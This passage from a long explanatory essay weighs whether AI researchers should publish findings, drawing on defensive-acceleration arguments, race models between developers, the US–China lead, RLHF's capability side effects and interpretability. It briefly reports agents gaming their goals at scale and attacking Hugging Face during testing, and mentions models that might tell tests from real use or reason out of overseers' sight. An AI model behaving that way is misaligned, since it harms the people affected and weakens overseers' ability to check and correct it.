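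The results also assume sensible policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect growth to reduce risk partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. They say their paper does not support the view that society should never give up much for safety, a view they think one might read in Andreessen's manifesto. One commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the same family of models as a reason to give safety more weight relative to faster growth.

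### What this means for a single finding

One paper changes the date of advanced AI very little, but even a small change could save many lives. In the earlier worked example, publishing a method with a 1.3x gain brought AI forward by 23 days for milestones in the first six months. If superintelligence arrived in that period and could prevent every death from its first day, arriving 23 days sooner would save about 3.9 million lives. For a milestone two years out, the direct effect would be one or two days, which would save at most 340,000 lives under the same assumption. The real number would be smaller, because some deaths have nothing to do with medicine and new treatments take time to reach people.

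The added risk shrinks in proportion to the time lost. If a lost year of safety research raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point, 23 lost days raise it by about 0.06 of a point, or five million expected deaths among eight billion people. A small change in the date makes both the benefit and the harm of publication smaller, so an author who is unsure which is larger for a year's delay will be just as unsure for a day's.

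Accelerationists are confident that speeding up AI progress is never enough reason to withhold a finding. They think an author with no other reason, such as a serious danger of misuse, should publish promptly and in enough detail for others to use the work. They would release the 1.3-times method whether dangerous capability was four months or three years away. Applied consistently, their rule also counts against commercial secrecy, such as OpenAI's decision not to publish its recipe for o1. Accelerationists could answer that companies would do less research if they couldn't profit from it, but that wouldn't justify secrecy by a university group with nothing to sell.

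Bostrom's argument leads to the same rule until AGI arrives, with an exception afterwards. If the leading developer has paused to make its system safer, an author could reasonably withhold a finding that would help a rival end the pause.

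## Defensive acceleration: judging a finding by what it speeds up

Supporters of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, want technologies that protect people to arrive before those that endanger them, so they judge a finding by how it affects that order. Pessimists and accelerationists mostly argue about whether AI should arrive sooner or later. D/acc supporters think that question is too coarse because a published finding rarely speeds up every technology equally.

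Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, introduced the term in *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees that delaying technology is very costly, but he thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves unusual care. Unchained quotes him as saying that the "d" stands for defensive, or perhaps decentralized or differential. He also complains that too many plans from both camps would give a small group extreme power.

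His view is compatible with slowing AI down. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed holding AI users, deployers and developers responsible for harm, and building a worldwide "soft pause" into industrial computing hardware, according to Coinlive. Andreessen would presumably reject the pause. A pessimist might welcome it, but pessimists judge a finding mainly by its effect on alignment, while d/acc covers many other kinds of protection. The programme for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) lists biological defence, public epistemics (how a society works out what is true) and physical resilience. It also lists longevity and decentralized AI, which shows how loosely people can use the word "defensive".

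Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues set out a more exact version in *Differential technology development* (2022). They recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Defensive technologies protect against a danger, safety technologies make the dangerous technology itself less harmful, and substitutes, such as low-emission energy, do the same job at lower risk. This requires people to foresee a technology's effects and to have some influence over its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can help even when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

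### How to sort a finding

For a single publication, these ideas lead to a three-step procedure.

1. Name the uses. List what people could do with the finding, and match each dangerous use with whatever would protect against it. A faster way to find software flaws helps attackers break in, and it also helps maintainers repair the flaws.
2. Estimate how much publication brings each one forward. This is the counterfactual speed-up again, but for each use separately. The date that counts is when people start using the protection. A repair protects a hospital only once the hospital has installed it.
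3. Compare. If publication brings the protection forward by p months and the danger by q months, the protection's lead changes by p − q.

When the protection is alignment, this lead is the slack in the pessimists' model. Suppose attackers will be able to exploit a certain kind of flaw in 10 months, and maintainers will have repaired most such flaws in 12 months. The table uses invented figures to show the effects three publications might have.

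| Publication | Protection in use (months) | Danger arrives (months) | Protection's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| A tool that writes repairs (p = 4, q = 1) | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| A faster way to find flaws (p = 2, q = 3) | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| A better general training method (p = 1, q = 1) | 11 | 9 | −2 |

An accelerationist would publish all three. A d/acc supporter would publish the repair tool, even though it helps attackers a little, and would hold back the flaw finder or give it to maintainers first.

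The subtraction works for one danger at a time. If a finding protects bank accounts but makes it easier to engineer a virus, comparing months isn't enough, because someone also has to judge how bad each danger is. Having protection before the danger arrives also matters more for some dangers than others. Countries dealt with smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer after living with them for years. If AI escaped human control, there might be no chance to fix it afterwards, so the protection would have to come first.

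### Speeding up tools that help society cope with AI

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, apply this thinking to AI itself. They want more people to work on three groups of AI tools that would help society handle the dangers of AI. Some tools would help people see what is coming, such as systems for forecasting and fact-checking. Others would help rivals cooperate, for example by negotiating agreements or checking that countries keep to a treaty. The rest would deal with particular dangers, by automating alignment research, improving information security or screening for dangerous viruses. They acknowledge that tools for cooperation could also help a small group take power.

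Extra effort might bring the most profitable of these tools forward by only weeks or months, because companies will build them soon anyway, but it might bring less profitable ones forward by years. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small gain could matter when AI is advancing quickly, because a protection could then arrive before the danger it guards against. They suggest collecting specialised training data, designing tests that developers can train against, building software around existing models, persuading companies to set aside computing power, and making the tools easier to adopt. Several of these would produce something an author could publish.

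Some tools would also speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, expect a negotiation tool to do this very little. It might attract investment to AI, but it might also draw talented people away from more central work. Automating one field of research is more likely to help automate others. In that case, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later.

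Supporters of defensive acceleration prefer speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones, partly because anyone can do it alone. If one developer holds back a bad application, another may build it. Similarly, withholding a dangerous finding works only until somebody else publishes it, while publishing a protective finding can start helping people at once.

### The security proofs of October 2026

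bitbank's *Vitalik氏、AI共生時代のイーサリアム構想を更新*, a Japanese article on a later update from Buterin, lists code verification among the practical uses of AI he has in mind. In October 2026 Anthropic and a startup called Theorem showed what AI could do in this area.

Developers often test software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of strange inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can reveal flaws, but it can't show that none are left. Anthropic and Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements about the compiled program, such as that it will exit normally on every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote proofs of these statements, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because Rocq rejects any proof that contains a mistake.

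The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Such proofs used to take so much work that people wrote them only for a few important programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system, and about three for the CompCert compiler, though both proofs established much more than the absence of crashes. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026, in Russian).

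A proof that a flaw doesn't exist is unusually useful to defenders, because it stays valid however skilled attackers become. A list of flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 72.4% of trials.

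However, the proofs protect less than the number of libraries suggests. They apply to a simplified model of a computer that runs one thread at a time, and don't cover faulty hardware. They also leave out most logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, such as by showing a file to the wrong user. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus think that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

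The project's outputs differ in how much they would help coding models generally:

| Output | What it protects | Likely help to coding models |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | Everyone who installs them | Very little |
| Finished proofs | Users of the proved code, against crashes | Some, as training examples |
| Statements that Claude couldn't prove | Nobody yet, but others can try to prove them | More, as hard problems with automatic grading |
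| Techniques for writing long proofs | Any software people apply them to | Most, because they may carry over to other long tasks |

Automatic grading matters because developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, as DeepSeek did with R1, and a proof checker grades answers very reliably. The skill isn't specific to security. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls it "very surprising" that Claude Code, a general coding agent, is so good at this kind of proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days.

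EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing statements it couldn't prove, proofs for code that needed no changes, and some of the components that the proofs rely on. The d/acc test seems to favour this release. Frontier developers can already produce many checkable problems, so a few hundred more would hardly speed them up, but the proofs let outsiders confirm that the libraries are as safe as Anthropic says. A new training method that made Claude better at writing proofs would be a harder case, because rivals could use it to make their own models better at programming in general.

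### Findings that speed up everything

In a footnote, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt exempt learning algorithms and most architectures from their proposal, because these are usually too general to speed up one application ahead of another. That exemption covers the transformer, OpenAI's recipe for o1 and the 1.3-times training method. Sorting findings by what they speed up therefore works worst for the ones that speed AI up most, since those help with almost everything. Alignment research has mixed cases too, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and training from human feedback.

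In the earlier table, the general training method brings protection and danger forward equally, so the lead stays at −2 months. Such a finding can still do harm, because protection often depends on work that AI doesn't speed up. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which people had been able to review only about 6,000. If better models doubled the number found while people reviewed at the same pace, the backlog would grow from about 23,000 to 52,000, and an attacker with the same models would need only one exploitable flaw.

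This bottleneck may ease as AI gets better at checking its own findings. Anthropic reports that reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were that serious. Maintainers could perhaps trust the model about whether a flaw exists, but they would still need people to decide what to fix first. Until that changes, a general gain in capability will often help attackers sooner than defenders.

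### Who gets the method first

Supporters of d/acc can reply that even a general method doesn't reach everyone at once. A developer can use it to build a better model and give defenders access first, without publishing the method. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software. It has since offered open-source projects free scans by its strongest models.

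Such a head start is short. The best open models have recently been about four months behind the frontier, so defenders have about that long to find flaws, fix them and get people to install the fixes. Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. SC Media reports that Anthropic has said blocking suspicious requests will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work.

Keeping the method secret while sharing the model also leaves control with the company that owns both. Buterin objects to plans that rely on a small group using its power wisely, so the defensive and decentralized parts of d/acc conflict here. A university group may have no model to offer defenders, in which case it can only publish its training method, withhold it or pass it to a company it trusts.

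What people build with a method can also change the order of arrival. If alignment researchers already have good data and tests when a general method comes out, they can use it as soon as anyone else can. A company could also reserve the first months of extra computing power for security and alignment work. Some general methods may even favour safer kinds of AI. In their appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of agents that combine a language model with ordinary software. The workings of these agents are easier to follow than those of agents trained as a single system. By the same reasoning, an author might publish a method that improves written reasoning but withhold one that lets models reason without writing it down. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn, though, that advancing a whole approach to AI may speed up progress more than building one application does.

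This reply is convincing for a company that controls access to its models and is willing to spend money on defence. It is much weaker for a method that anyone can copy from a paper, because its author can't control who uses it first or what they build.

### The d/acc test

An author who accepts this view should publish a finding if it would speed up putting a protection into use more than it would speed up the danger. A bug fix or a finished proof easily meets this test. If the finding would speed up the danger more, the author should withhold it or, if defenders can act on it before others rediscover it, give it to them first.

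D/acc gives no clear answer about the 1.3-times training method. The method would speed up both attack and defense, so its author would have to guess whether defenders could keep up with attackers who had the same better models. An author who can't make that guess has to decide whether faster AI progress is good or bad overall, which is the question d/acc was supposed to replace.

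## How publication changes the race between developers

A published finding can make AI more dangerous without bringing the most capable AI closer. If the leading developer already uses the 1.3-times method privately, publication only helps the others catch up, and the leader may feel less able to hold a model back for safety work. This is a race effect, meaning a change in how hard developers or states compete and how much safety they give up to do so.

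### What openness does to a lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expects a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress. It could do more to narrow the gaps between developers, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them would then be close to the front when superintelligence is within reach.

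A developer with a narrow lead may be unable to pause. Suppose safeguards take six months of extra work after the rest of a system is finished. A developer a year ahead can do the work and still launch first, while one a month ahead would lose its place to any rival that skips it. The more rivals are close behind, the more likely one of them is to skip it. A narrow lead also rules out safeguards that make a system worse. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it and stay ahead.

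Openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise advanced AI, which is a reason Elon Musk gave for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepts this, but he worries that many independent powers would fail to coordinate, which could be catastrophic if some future weapon is much easier to use than to defend against. He also doubts that rival AIs would keep each other in check, since AIs built on the same published code may all have the same flaw. He thinks a tighter race raises the risk of extinction on balance. He finds such a race easier to defend for someone who cares mainly about people alive now, because those people would gain far more from getting a small share of AI's benefits instead of none than from getting a large share instead of a small one.

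His verdict depends on what a developer discloses:

| Disclosure | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Costly late, much less so early | Early findings would have spread anyway before the final stage |
| Safety methods | Good, if they give away little else | Every developer can use them |
| Capability levels and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
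| Goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals who trust the winner have less reason to cut corners |

The first row suggests that a developer should be open early and secretive later. But Bostrom notes that a developer who can stop sharing at any time hasn't really promised to share the benefits of advanced AI.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the conflict between safety and winning in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI. With probability s the AI works; otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

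A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, if each team knows only its own capability, c, its best safety level is s = c/2. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to the maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the other team could win by abandoning safety altogether. The table shows the chance of disaster when the leader's capability is 1.6.

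| What the teams know | Rival at 1.4 | Rival at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | 20% | 20% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% |

Knowing a rival's position makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safe. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both. If neither team knows even its own capability, the chance is zero, because both choose full safety. With e at 0.5, the 33% and 42% fall to 19% and 23%.

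To apply the same model to publication, suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, e is still 1, and someone publishes a method that adds 0.3 to the capability of any team that didn't already have the method.

| Who publishes | Leader | Laggard | Lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader, which already uses the method | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
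| The laggard, which already uses the method | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 30% |
| A university group, and both teams adopt it | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the model, publication by the leader is the most dangerous case, even though the best available capability stays at 1.2. Publication by the university group raises the best capability to 1.5 but doesn't change the danger. However, the model doesn't include calendar time, so it omits the loss of time for alignment work that pessimists would say the university group had caused.

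### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

These percentages are so extreme because the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, state A beats state B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score))),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss. A score that is 0.1 higher wins 55% of the time when m is 2, 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50.

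Cutting safety is less tempting when it brings little advantage. For two states that know they are equally capable, with enmity at its maximum, the model gives a safety level of 2/m, capped at 1. The chance of disaster is therefore zero when m is 2, 50% when m is 4, and 80% when m is 10.

Public knowledge of where states stand in the race has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the net effect depends on m, which measures how likely a small lead is to settle the race. Public knowledge makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. So the warning from Armstrong and colleagues holds only if small leads are likely to settle the race.

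The cold war has an example of each effect. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented some of that build-up. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, the United States saw how close the rivals were and sped up its own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they aren't a test of it.

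Nobody has measured m, the decisiveness of the race, for AI. Rivals have recently caught up within months, which suggests that a small lead does little to determine who wins. Recursive self-improvement could change that if a developer slightly ahead can use its AI to extend its lead. Publications may also raise m. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when everyone can see how resources turn into results, and the scaling laws made this relationship much clearer for language models.

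In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI laboratories publish capability results and still invest in safety, contrary to what the earlier model predicts. This is some evidence for a low m, but it is weaker now that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" have said that competitive pressure stops any one laboratory from slowing down alone, as Axios describes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

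Both models so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's work cause one too, states in the model took even less care, because each controlled only part of the risk. AI seems closer to this version, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, before any developer had won the race.

### News of what models can do

A developer can announce what its model can do without explaining how it built the model. Rivals get little technical help from such an announcement, but they learn how their own progress compares. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, this kind of information raises the danger.

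Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that developers and evaluators should share information about what AI models can do, even if this speeds up progress. He included test results, the tests themselves, and even small improvements in agent design when these are hard to separate from the results. A developer that underestimates its models will take too few precautions, and may wrongly assume that its models can't distinguish a test from real use. Governments also tend to act on what AI can visibly do. People inside the companies already have a good sense of what AI can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Christiano's estimate, which he called a wild guess, was that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration.

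News of a capability probably speeds up a field less once its main developers are already investing as much as they can. In 2020 they weren't, and GPT-3 gave Google and DeepMind a reason to build very large models. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Rivals all learned from the announcement that such a model was possible, but they were already investing as much as they could. The news also pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, according to Axios.

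Publication can affect how carefully developers work. A government that learns a model is dangerous may restrain the whole industry, if it is able and willing to act. But a developer that learns it is two months behind a rival may shorten its safety tests.

### Overhang

The overhang in Christiano's defence of early language models consisted of unused chips, but unpublished methods can also accumulate and cause a sudden jump later. Suppose university groups withhold ten methods, each giving a 1.3-fold gain, and no developer rediscovers them. If all ten were released together and their gains multiplied, the total gain would be 1.3¹⁰, or about 14-fold. That is more than a year of progress at the twelvefold yearly rate used earlier, and developers would get it as fast as they could adopt the methods.

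A secret method that a developer already uses adds to that developer's lead rather than to an overhang. It can still cause a jump if it leaks, because rivals catch up all at once and the developer loses its lead without warning.

Christiano applied the argument to language model agents. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on making agents out of them, so a little extra investment could later have brought a large and sudden gain. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, because the easy improvements would be gone. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much to safety researchers once AI was very powerful. The two guesses cancel out:

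0.5 days returned × 2 = 1 day lost.

Christiano thought extra time for policy would grow in value even faster, which would make the early speed-up worthwhile. But the half-day figure can't apply to every input. Speeding up all inputs by a day brings AI forward by a day, so if speeding up neglected inputs slows progress later, speeding up some others by a day must bring AI forward by more than a day. Christiano put better chips in that second group. An author can use the overhang argument for a neglected line of research that developers would otherwise rush to pick up later. The argument is much weaker for a method in an area where thousands of people already work.

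Another of his reasons for welcoming better agents was that they might become as useful as people before they seriously gamed their goals. That reason has held up badly, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident gamed their goals on a large scale. His case for sharing capability news doesn't depend on it.

### The lead over China

In the first race model, the size of the leader's lead determines how much safety it can adopt without being overtaken. Amodei's limit on pacing also depends on the size of the lead. Berkowitz reports that Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China.

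A publication can use up part of that allowance. Suppose the American lead is 120 days, roughly the lag of the best open models, many of which are Chinese. That would cover two of the 60-day waits Amodei wants after each more capable model, or one 90-day wait. Suppose an American company then publishes a 1.3-times method that its Chinese rivals lack, which saves them about 40 days. The lead shrinks to 80 days until the time when the rivals would have found the method themselves, and 80 days is enough for one 60-day wait but not for a 90-day wait.

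David Sacks, a former Trump official, rejects the idea of using the lead to slow down. On the day of Amodei's essay, he highlighted the argument that a slowdown just lets adversaries without such scruples catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, likewise sides with Trump's view that winning the race comes first. Rivalry gives people who hold this view a strong reason to withhold capability findings from China, but they would be happy for the same findings to speed up American companies.

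Others doubt that a few months' lead matters so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination. He thinks manufacturing, energy and alliances count as well. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is its AI compute, about nine times China's. By his estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, the American laboratory could rebuild a lost four-month lead in under five months.

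If Parrack is right, publishing a method sets the United States back less than you would expect from the 40-day figure. A method that works best with a great deal of compute, as the transformer seems to, might even widen the American lead. Parrack also calls the lead illusory as long as China can copy algorithmic secrets, steal a model's weights or train on its outputs. Withholding papers does little good while China can still do these things.

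In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. This is practical, since no government can recall a method that foreign developers have already read. But it means the controls don't address publication, which is the most direct way for a Chinese method to reach American companies. DeepSeek published its R1 method, for example. In the race model, a laggard's publication can only increase the leader's margin or leave it unchanged.

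### Who is ahead and how careful they are

Publication helps a laggard, but the leader can't ask for anything in return. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, rivals can sometimes avoid a race by agreeing that the laggard won't pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader will share other technical discoveries. The laggard keeps the pact because the leader would otherwise stop sharing, so a leader that publishes everything has nothing to offer in such a pact.

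The effect of closing the gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up adds a danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a related model, a wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow one when the rivals are very hostile. In that case, a finding that helps the laggard might reduce the danger, though publishing on that basis would be risky.

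This assumes that the rivals would be equally careful in the same position, which may be false. Suppose a careless leader has an 80% chance of winning and would run a 40% risk of disaster if it won, while a careful laggard would run a 10% risk. The overall risk is 34%. A publication that gives each developer an even chance of winning lowers it to 25%. But if the closer race makes each of them accept ten percentage points more risk, the total rises to 35%, slightly higher than before publication. The author also has to be right about which developer is careful, and most developers probably think that they are the careful one.

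Someone who cares mainly about race effects would therefore first ask which developers lack the finding. They would withhold a method that a careful leader already uses, especially if advanced AI is near. They would usually publish safety methods, and would publish capability levels when a government might act on them or when a small lead matters little. If a university group has the 1.3-times method and all the leading developers could adopt it equally fast, race effects give no reason to publish or withhold it, and the group must still ask whether earlier AI is better or worse.

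## Safety research that also makes models more capable

Almost everyone who worries about a race between developers wants them to publish safety methods. That advice is easy to follow if a method only makes models safer, but many safety methods also make them more capable or easier to sell. A capability side effect, or capabilities externality, is the gain in general capability that a piece of safety research brings. If the side effect is large enough, an alignment finding is an acceleration hazard. In the slack model, publishing the finding still helps if doing so speeds up alignment by more than it speeds up dangerous capability.

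### Human feedback and ChatGPT

A language model fresh from its first stage of training only continues text. If a user types a question, it may add more questions, because the web is full of lists of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it answer:

1. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.
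3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a step towards supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Critics say that a safety technique had made a text predictor into a product and started a race between Google and Microsoft.

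In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended that research. He thinks researchers can't get far with harder alignment problems until they have the basic solution working, and more ambitious proposals, in which AI helps people judge other AI, use the same methods. He argued that RLHF did little to speed up AI, because imitation learning, where a model copies examples of good answers, works nearly as well, and others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He expects the side effects of safety research to be a small part of total AI progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed anything up. His wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

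Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, the free access, and the public's failure to notice how good models had already become. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model tuned on examples and one tuned with RLHF, and the difference was real but modest.

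Christiano and Habryka's disagreement narrowed when they put numbers on it. Habryka's $10 billion was 2–5% of his estimate of total AI investment. Christiano then guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be at least 4 to 8 weeks.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, was notoriously hostile to some users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka inferred that companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. Another commenter thought poor training examples were the cause, since the chatbot also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Both sides could be partly right if RLHF does little for the average answer but prevents many of the embarrassing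 ones.

This dispute is mostly about doing the research and selling the result, rather than publishing it. Even if OpenAI had published nothing, it would have had RLHF and could have released ChatGPT. According to Christiano, Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT's release and used it for research without publicity. So the release probably did much more than the papers to attract investment, and withholding the papers would mainly have slowed OpenAI's rivals.

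### Whether small gains compound

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture, denies that others would reliably have done the same work soon. It argues that before ChatGPT, an obvious idea could go unused because few researchers worked at the cutting edge and the market put little pressure on them. The essay gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step. It reports that a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread. A commenter replied that laboratories had often discussed the idea, and that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it.

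The essay also rejects Christiano's overhang argument, because using up an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner. It adds that small early gains compound, so a modest side effect today could bring catastrophe much closer.

Whether gains compound in this way depends on how AI capability grows. If it grows exponentially, a given gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, whether the finding comes ten years before the milestone or one. Commenters made this point, and also pointed out that the "small" gain in the essay's graph shortened the time remaining before catastrophe by a third to a half.

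The essay would be right if gains in capability sped up further progress more strongly, as they might under recursive self-improvement. For example, if the speed of progress rises with the square of capability, a 10% gain removes one eleventh of the time left before capability grows without limit. That is about 11 months if ten years remain and one month if one year remains. The essay doesn't argue for such a model.

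Conjecture's argument about incentives is better. Money and prestige favour capability research, so people will find plausible excuses for it more easily than good reasons against it, and any group can act on such an excuse without the agreement of others. Conjecture therefore wants overwhelming evidence before anyone speeds up AI for the sake of alignment. But it is mainly arguing against deliberate acceleration, and the case for such a strict standard is weaker when the acceleration is an unintended side effect.

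### Comparing the side effect with the benefit

A commenter on the Conjecture essay estimated the cost of side effects by multiplying three numbers:

- A, the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers: 1–10%
- B, how much a safety researcher speeds up capability, compared with doing capability research full time: 10%
- C, how many months of safety progress it would take to make up for losing one month to faster capability: 10

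With A at 10%, a month of safety research brings capability forward by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months. Multiplying by C gives a harm equal to 0.1 months of safety progress, or 10% of what the research achieved. The commenter thought most of the disagreement was about B.

| B | Cost if A is 1% | Cost if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% of the benefit | 10% of the benefit |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 10 times | 100% | 10 times the benefit |

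A B of ten means that a safety researcher advances capabilities ten times as much as someone who works on them full time. That sounds absurd as an average, but one finding like RLHF could raise the average a lot. The commenter also warned against avoiding whole topics, arguing that giving up 30% of them would reduce output by more than 30% because researchers would crowd into the rest.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

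Anthropic's interpretability researchers found induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier use of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" the next time it reads "Marie". Work like this might eventually show whether a model is deceiving people, but engineers who understand why a model works can also improve it.

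In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed showing the riskiest safety findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They also thought that the more useful a finding is for alignment, the more useful it probably is for capability. If so, interpretability may have done little for capability only because researchers didn't yet understand much.

Others who gave Hobbhahn and Chan their opinions were less worried about publishing. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wanted a large, open field and accepted some side effects. He told newcomers to relax, because a first project was unlikely to have any effect. Stephen Casper thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it.

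Nate Soares supported interpretability research but didn't want all of it done in the open indefinitely. His institute already kept much of its own research private. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon, 2023) quotes his warning that if the field succeeds well enough to matter, it will find serious capability improvements "before it saves us". In 2023, Soares thought the field wasn't close to that point. He hoped for a network across organisations whose members would share findings and promise not to use them for capability. He thought keeping outright capability research private was much more urgent.

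Mckernon recommends studying what a model values rather than how it plans, since knowledge of its planning could help someone improve it. He also considers it safer to make models understandable to people than to other AI systems, which might use the knowledge to improve themselves. That distinction is harder to maintain now that AI agents do a growing share of labs' research and can use the same tools as human researchers.

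### Hungry Hungry Hippos

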